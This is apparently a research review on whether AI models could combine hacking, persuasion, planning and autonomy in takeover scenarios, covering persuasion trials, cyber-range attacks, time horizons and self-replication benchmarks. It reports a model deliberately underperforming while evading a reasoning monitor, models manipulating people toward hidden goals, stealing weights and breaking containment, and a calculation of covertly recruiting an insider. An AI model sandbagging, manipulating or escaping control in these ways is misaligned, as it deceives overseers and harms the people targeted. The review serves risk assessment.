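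Refusals distort the scores too. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, compared with 80% for experts. Its score rises to 90% if OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper limit on what the model knows, so Astra scores above the experts partly because of questions it refused to answer. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. A model that often refuses in a domain will therefore look weak or strong there depending on how the evaluator scores refusals, which has little to do with the model's ability.

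Safeguards further widen the gap between what a model can do and what the system built on it can do. When Fable 5.2's filters flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older, less capable Claude model usually answers instead. The underlying model has the skills of Mythos 5.2, but ordinary customers use a system that is top-ranked at programming and much weaker at hacking.

A model could also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning detected less than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably if the model attempted it. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is not evidence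 that it underperformed in its real tests. But it makes a low score weaker evidence of inability than it was for earlier models, while a high score is as informative as before. Separately, OpenAI treats all of its results as lower bounds because better tools, longer runs or further training might bring out more capability.

### The gap in manipulation testing

Manipulation gets less attention in system cards than the other abilities that takeover scenarios rely on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally included persuasion as a category, but the company removed it in the April 2025 revision. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially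 in high-stakes situations.

Astra's ratings show that it is both an exceptional hacker and a strong biologist, but because of OpenAI's decision, they don't show whether it is also an exceptional persuader. It might be, since nothing in its results suggests otherwise.

Anthropic tests a related skill by scoring how well a version of a model with reduced safety training can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly less capable on this test than the older Mythos 5.1. On every cyber test in the same document, Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1, and in AI research it was level or slightly ahead. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on the domain, even though the same company built both within a few months. The gap on the influence test is small, and because the operation is simulated,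 a model can do well without persuading any real people.

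## Experiments on persuasion

In a typical persuasion trial, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group hears no such argument or chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points means opinions moved by a tenth of the scale on average, not that one person in ten changed sides.

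These trials take months, so they lag behind model releases. The newest models in the trials below date from early 2026, and none of the trials includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Size and training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

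Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had given identical chat training, but only an estimated 0.32 among models that companies had trained in their own ways, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size is a rough proxy for general ability, so general ability seems to predict persuasion across a wide range of models but much less among the leading ones. Those are the relevant models when we ask whether the best hacker is also the best persuader.

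Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, mattered more than scale. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.76. The later version also beat GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), which are both probably much larger. In a direct comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 that the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, so some of the gain may have come from better general ability.

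Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, equal to or slightly above that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations gave no significant gain.

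Models told to rely on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the listener added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

### Adding persuasion to a system

If a small model tuned for persuasion can persuade about as well as a frontier model, the best persuader and the best hacker may be different systems. But the same result also makes it easy to approximate a system that combines the best of each capability. An operator could train the hacking model to persuade, or let it call on a tuned persuader whenever it needs to talk to someone.

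This is more expensive than it sounds, for two reasons. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model relied on a much larger one to select its responses. The training data also required conversations with real people. At £12 an hour, which several of the same researchers paid in a later trial, 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000 in talking time alone. A company or government could easily afford that, but an AI in hiding would have to find both the money and the participants.

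The method also did much less for models that were already good at persuasion. Across the leading companies' models, the reward model added an average of 0.63 points. The method can help a weak persuader catch up with few resources, but there is little evidence that it would make a strong one much more persuasive.

### Which model persuades best

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared companies' models directly in two trials with 19,145 participants. In the second, in November 2025, four models argued against each participant's existing view on either the US minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. The researchers gave half the chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and told the other half to use information. The table shows how far support for the policy moved in the chatbot's direction, in percentage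 points of participants:

| Model | Plain instruction | Told to use information | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of the four models overall. Chen and colleagues note that it also had a reputation as the best model for coding, acting as an agent and using a computer. This gives some support to the joint-peak assumption, since one model was at or near the top in both autonomy and persuasion. Grok 4 is a counterexample. It had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, about twice the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier, but it was the least persuasive of the four.

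The ranking also depends on the instructions. GPT-5 with the plain instruction did as well as Claude with its better one. The instruction to use information, which had worked best in the British trials, nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Most of these figures have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so the gaps between neighbouring models are uncertain. However, the minimum-wage results alone put the models in the same order, with smaller errors.

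The models' ranking hardly matters for the many scenarios that only need an AI to persuade better than an ordinary political advertisement, because all the models did. In the first trial, on immigration, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds moved support by 13.5 points, while Grok 4, again the weakest model, moved it by 18.8.

### Contests with people

Early studies comparing AI with human persuaders had conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context. Many of the human persuaders also had no reason to try hard.

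*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A partner, either a person or Claude, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants followed Claude 67.5% of the time and humans 59.9%. They got 70.2% of questions right without a partner, 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1% when Claude did. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

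*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including experts, in four trials with 6,923 listeners between October 2025 and May 2026. Several of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute. Ordinary paid participants moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. The AI models averaged about 13 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive of them.

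The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Of the 275 people who tried to persuade someone in the first two trials, none reliably beat the AI's average.

Much of the AI's lead came from the volume of text it produced. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

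In scenarios where an AI pretends to be a person, it would have to give up the conditions under which it scored highest, because no person can type 300 words in a second. Listeners rated the slower AI as more human. Peak persuasion and convincing impersonation therefore conflict to some extent, even within one model. The loss in persuasiveness is modest, however, because an AI that only equals a coached champion debater is still very persuasive.

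### False claims and lost trust

Models tend to be less accurate when they persuade through volume of information. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less truthful. The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers estimate that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

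The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Listeners were also bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated only weakly (0.05) with the listener's sense that the partner had lied.

People follow an AI less after they notice it arguing for a wrong answer. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, some participants stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for other participants. The same experience barely changed how often participants followed human persuaders. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further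 question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth.

An AI that has to deceive the same official for months might therefore do worse than its results in a single conversation suggest. But the quiz made Claude argue for wrong answers at random, including ones the listener could easily recognise as wrong, whereas an AI with any skill at planning would tell the truth until a lie was worth the risk.

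### From opinions to actions

A takeover plan usually needs people to do something, such as install a program or sign an order. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one trial and 19.7 in another.

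The combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so the model that scores highest on an opinion test may not be the best at getting people to act. Across 15 combinations in the first trial, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated. The second trial had a similar result. Instructions to give information about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures (16.2 points), while a mixture of techniques produced the most (23.7).

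The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI looking for human helpers would probably do better to find sympathisers than to convert opponents.

The canvassers in the contest with experts also competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations. They came from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p.

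Google DeepMind, whose safety framework has a critical level for manipulation, has studied less honest methods. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. In another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments.

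In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it did not. Yet the two versions were often equally successful, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less success. Compared with the cards, Gemini did best in finance and worst in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The health cards were unusually convincing, which may explain part of that difference. Still, a single score for persuasion can hide large differences between subjects and between countries.

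### Weeks, costs and wary targets

Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bribes researchers, and Agent-5 in *AI 2027* wins the confidence of senior officials. These researchers and officials have careers to lose, colleagues to consult and time to change their minds, whereas participants in the persuasion trials are paid to listen, usually for about ten minutes, and give up at most a signature or a small bonus.

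The effects weaken a great deal over time. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The conversations about Save the Children no longer had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months. One conversation is a poor way to keep someone loyal. An AI could keep talking to its target, but few experiments have tested that. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of conversations in which people discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, was a response to this gap.

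Suspicion may also help people resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave some protection to the participants who saw it. A security officer at an AI company would have had more preparation than these participants.

The trial closest to the scenarios concerns romance scams, in which criminals befriend someone online for weeks before asking for money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, told 22 participants that they would spend a week messaging two people. One was an AI that imitated human texting habits. Participants trusted it more than the human and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The AI did this without the many facts that win political arguments, so having to type at human speed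 may hinder an impersonator less when the aim is friendship.

The experiment had only 22 participants, so these rates would have changed a lot if a few people had behaved differently. The participants also knew they were in a study, and nobody tried to take their savings. In the scam compounds that the researchers investigated through 145 interviews with insiders, 87% of the staff find victims and build trust, and senior staff then take over to extract the money. The experiment covers finding victims and building trust much better than it covers extracting money.

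### Small effects at scale

Weak persuasion could still be dangerous if an AI can talk to millions of people at once. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues that the low cost of AI persuasion would let terrorists radicalise vulnerable people and let political groups target hundreds of thousands of social media users with tailored messages.

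Personalisation is the weaker half of this argument, since it added only 0.43 points in the 2025 trials. But those trials used listeners' opinions and basic facts about them, and an AI with access to someone's private messages would know much more about that person. It could also use blackmail, which no ethics board would let researchers test properly.

Scale is the stronger half of the argument, but it depends on reaching people. Suppose an AI talks with 2% of the voters in a two-candidate election and persuades 5% of them to switch sides. One voter in a thousand changes candidate, and the margin moves by 0.2 percentage points. If the AI reaches 20% of voters, the margin moves by 2 points, enough to decide many elections. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would have the same effect as doubling its audience. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long political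 arguments with a chatbot without being paid.

Approaching many people helps much less when the plan has to stay secret. Suppose an AI wants one insider at a company, and each employee it approaches has a 0.5% chance of agreeing and a 1% chance of reporting the approach. If their decisions are independent, then after 100 approaches there is a 39% chance that at least one has agreed and a 63% chance that at least one has reported it. To recruit an insider safely, the AI would need to be very persuasive with the few people it approached, or very good at choosing them.

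## Tests that require several skills in one task

Most dangerous-capability tests, including persuasion trials, measure one ability at a time. A model that does well on every such test may still fail when a task needs several abilities at once. It may lose track of what it found ten hours earlier, fail to notice that a step has failed, or produce a result that the next step cannot use. An end-to-end test can reveal these failures because the model passes only if it completes a whole multi-step task.

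### Attacks on simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that AIs can try to attack. In the range called The Last Ones, the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and work out what unfamiliar programs do. The attack has 32 steps, and a run can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A model can't process that much text at once, so the software condenses the earlier work as the run goes on.

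The first model to complete The Last Ones was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. It usually failed to finish the attack even though it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which test single hacking skills. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty.

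OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. It scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on expert capture-the-flag tasks (71.4% against 68.6%, according to gentic.news), but completed The Last Ones in only two of ten attempts, or three of ten according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, either figure is compatible with the two models being equally good.

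In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10, according to results quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. The April version had got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower's simulated network, so its failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

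The table shows how many attempts succeeded. A dash means that the institute's published results include no figure.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
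| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

A small improvement in each step can explain a large improvement in the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that got each step right 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. Tests of single skills would barely show the difference between those per-step success rates, so a forecaster who watches only the separate skills could be surprised by how quickly complete attacks become possible.

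AI's cyber capabilities grew faster than the institute expected. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the spring models then exceeded that trend too.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easier than most real targets. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

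### Zero Energy

The institute's next major range, Zero Energy, was meant to stay difficult for some time. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. In the earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy had no such path, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had missed.

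The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run. One other GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, though more time or different instructions might have helped. Successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median cost was $168.

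The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that one system can combine hacking, planning and autonomy for many hours and recover from its own mistakes. That covers three of the four abilities in the joint-peak assumption, although the planning spans hours or days rather than months.

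The conditions still favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The next version of the range will have separate tests for starting outside and inside the network.

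Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This made it easier to search but left fewer ways in. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts would be unlikely (less than 5%) if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network were below 78%. But all the runs attacked the same network. They show that the model can break into that network repeatedly, but they are much weaker evidence of what share of other hardened networks it could break into. A single flaw that the designers overlooked might have been enough for every run.

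The institute has not yet tested other companies' newest models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, on Zero Energy, so Astra's result does not show which company's model is strongest at complete attacks.

### Parts and wholes in one assessment

A better comparison between single skills and complete operations comes from a company that tested the same model on both. The security lab Irregular worked with OpenAI to give GPT-6 Astra three sets of challenges, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol:

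| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Complete scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |

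Astra solved 20 of the 22 single-skill challenges (91%) and 9 of the 10 complete scenarios (90%) at least once. By this measure, having to combine skills barely lowered its success rate. But an attacker may get only one attempt, and Astra was less dependable on single attempts, completing a scenario 59% of the time on average. The scenarios require planning, adapting and recovering from failures, so a model has more chances to go wrong in them.

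Sol had also done well on most single skills, yet it completed only 27% of scenario attempts. Astra improved on Sol by 6 and 15 points on the first two kinds of single skill and by 32 points on the scenarios. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps would produce this pattern. A hypothetical scenario with eight independent steps succeeds 27% of the time if each step works 85% of the time, and 59% of the time if each works about 94% of the time.

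Evasion is the exception, because Astra was no better at it than Sol. Astra never failed at the other two kinds of single-skill challenge, so the two challenges it could not solve must both have tested evasion. Most takeover scenarios need an AI that stays hidden for a long time. The institute's ranges had no defenders, so they did not test evasion, at which Astra, the best-tested hacker of 2026, was mediocre and had stopped improving. Astra might not keep its perfect record on Zero Energy if a security team were monitoring the alerts.

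Irregular's challenges on real systems use current software and hardware, with no flaws planted in advance. Astra solved 86 of 226, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. The difficulty levels are Irregular's predictions, which don't always match how hard a challenge is for an AI.

Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. For this challenge, Irregular had turned off the sandbox, a barrier that confines a web page's code. Against an ordinary copy of the browser, the attack would have needed a second flaw to get through that barrier. OpenAI's 29-hour browser trial shows that Astra can find a complete attack route when it has enough time and helpers, but not how often it would do so within Irregular's limits.

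Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. Irregular and the institute both describe some targets as hardened, but Zero Energy was a hardened simulation that gave the attacker a head start, while the elite challenges were the toughest real systems Irregular could set. End-to-end tests now strongly support a scenario in which an AI breaks into a typical company, but not one in which it can break into any target it chooses.

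### Time horizons

METR's time horizon covers a wider range of work than the cyber ranges do. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025. METR first pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, if t is the time a person needs, the curve is

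p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work alone. The model usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person. A long task must be hard to split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. The measure therefore tests whether a model can keep a long piece of work coherent, which is a large part of planning and autonomy.

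The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

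A horizon of 27 hours is a statement about even odds, and a long operation needs better odds than that. The curve gives the horizon for any success rate q:

t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

As an illustration, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours then has an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours and a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes. The 8-minute figure could be far off, because METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But the horizon clearly shrinks as the required reliability rises, so a scenario writer should not assume that an AI given a string of day-long tasks will complete each one.

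An AI cannot always fix a failure by trying again. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so retrying could only help with the rest. A time horizon can therefore obscure the difference between tasks the model does reliably and tasks it cannot do at all.

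Statisticians and bloggers have checked how reliable AI time horizon estimates are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The speed of progress is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a measured horizon of 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62.

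The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most work, they involve nobody else and usually have answers that a computer can check. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

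*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a harsher comparison with data from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons estimated from METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap arises because he compares the companies' figures with extrapolations from a general index of benchmark scores, not with METR's direct measurements. Work inside a company also depends on context that a model may lack, but that limits models in real use and would also limit an AI that had taken over an unfamiliar organisation. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a horizon measured on tidy tasks as the length of real operation an AI can carry out.

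### Paid work from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do entire freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), using real jobs that clients had paid people to do in fields such as product design, animation, architecture and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must return finished work. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's version. An agent gets no partial credit for a project that is mostly done well but has a flaw that would make the client reject it.

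When the index appeared, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. A little over a year later, in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's launch page.

In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra finishes about 21% of freelance projects, the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and half as many as Fable. Yet Astra is one of the two models that broke into the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. The general factor in benchmark scores can miss such differences. Astra and Fable are both near the top on almost every benchmark, but the gap between them can be twofold when a test counts only finished work. No model tested on both cyber ranges and freelance work combines Astra's record on the first with Fable's on the second, although Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable's underlying model, might turn out to do so.

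The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's job, such as finding clients, agreeing on a price and winning over dissatisfied customers, because the agent is given each project with complete instructions. An AI that had to earn its own money, as Sable does in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would need those skills too.

### Copying itself to new computers

Self-replication combines more of the relevant skills than any freelance project. An AI would have to obtain its own weights, acquire money or computing power, install a working copy on a new machine and keep it running. RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides this into 20 families of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20. It could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights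 out of a poorly protected system, but struggled to pass some providers' identity checks and to set up a copy that would last.

RepliBench mostly tests the skills needed for self-replication separately. A model can pass a task about renting a computer without having earned the money for it, and a task about copying weights without having anywhere to store them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68% score in the TakeOverBench table is therefore not its chance of replicating itself. If a complete attempt required one task from each of four stages, and the model had an independent 68% chance of passing each task, it would succeed about 21% of the time.

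The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that success rates on these tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though the institute thought a real attempt was still unlikely to succeed. The models it tested are now old. Astra's performance on Zero Energy suggests that stealing weights from an ordinary company would be much easier for today's models than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in OpenAI's tests Astra broke parts of 10 of 22 simulated containment systems. Neither result covers earning money, passing an identity check or keeping copies running unnoticed, so it is much less certain whether a model could complete the whole sequence than whether it could complete the technical steps.

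### Doing it once and doing it every time

Even on simple tasks, models are less dependable than their scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they got credit only for questions they answered correctly and consistently over repeated tries and close variants.

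The gap between these figures shows that most of the model's failures are lapses on questions it can usually answer. If it had failed the same 3% of questions every time and no others, its consistent score would also be 97%. Instead, it failed about one question in seven at least once.

Lapses do more damage to a plan that repeats its steps than to one that performs each step once. Suppose a plan has ten kinds of step, each independent and about as hard as these questions. If the AI performs each step once, at 97%, the plan works 74% of the time. If it has to keep performing the same steps in changing circumstances, as an AI in hiding would for months, the chance that it is dependable at all ten is a better guide. At 86% each, that chance is 22%. With the 32 steps of The Last Ones, the two figures would be 38% and under 1%.

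Lapses are also the easiest failures to repair, because a second try usually works. An agent that checks its results can complete a long task even if it lapses often, which is probably partly why the Astra models worked on Zero Energy for 15 or 40 hours and succeeded every time. Retrying stops working once a lapse alerts a defender, so unreliability is a bigger problem for long scenarios that depend on secrecy than for long technical tasks.

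These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to hacking or persuasion. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. A model that misreads pictures may still work reliably at a command line. Kelly and colleagues' broader argument that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst still holds.

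### The skills that no test joins

All of the longer tests require a model to act alone, but they differ in what else they require:

| Test | Hacking | One long chain of steps | Persuading people | Opponents who react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's cyber ranges | yes | yes | no | no |
| Irregular's complete scenarios | yes | yes | none reported | none reported |
| METR's time horizons | in some tasks | yes | no | no |
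| Remote Labor Index | no | yes | no | no |
| RepliBench | in some tasks | no, mostly separate tasks | barely, in identity checks | no |

Several tests now combine hacking, planning and autonomy, and the best models do well on them. Nearly all of these tests leave out persuasion. None requires a model to win someone's cooperation and use it to break into a system, or to persuade someone using information it found by breaking into one.

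This gap matters because intruders often first get into a network by tricking an employee into revealing a password or opening a file. The Last Ones gives the model network access at the start, and the setup error in Zero Energy had a similar effect, so both tests begin just after the point where persuasion would have been most useful. Persuasive skill therefore doesn't affect a model's score, and the ranges may understate what a system skilled at both hacking and persuasion could do.

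There is some evidence that one model can be strong in both persuasion and hacking, at least compared with other models of early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the contest with expert debaters. In April 2026 it was second only to Mythos Preview on the hacking test The Last Ones, completing an average of 16 of the 32 steps. But different researchers ran the two tests, with different instructions and tools. The conversations in the persuasion test lasted minutes, and the model had nothing else to do during them. Nobody checked whether it could keep up a friendly conversation with an employee while hacking the employer's network.

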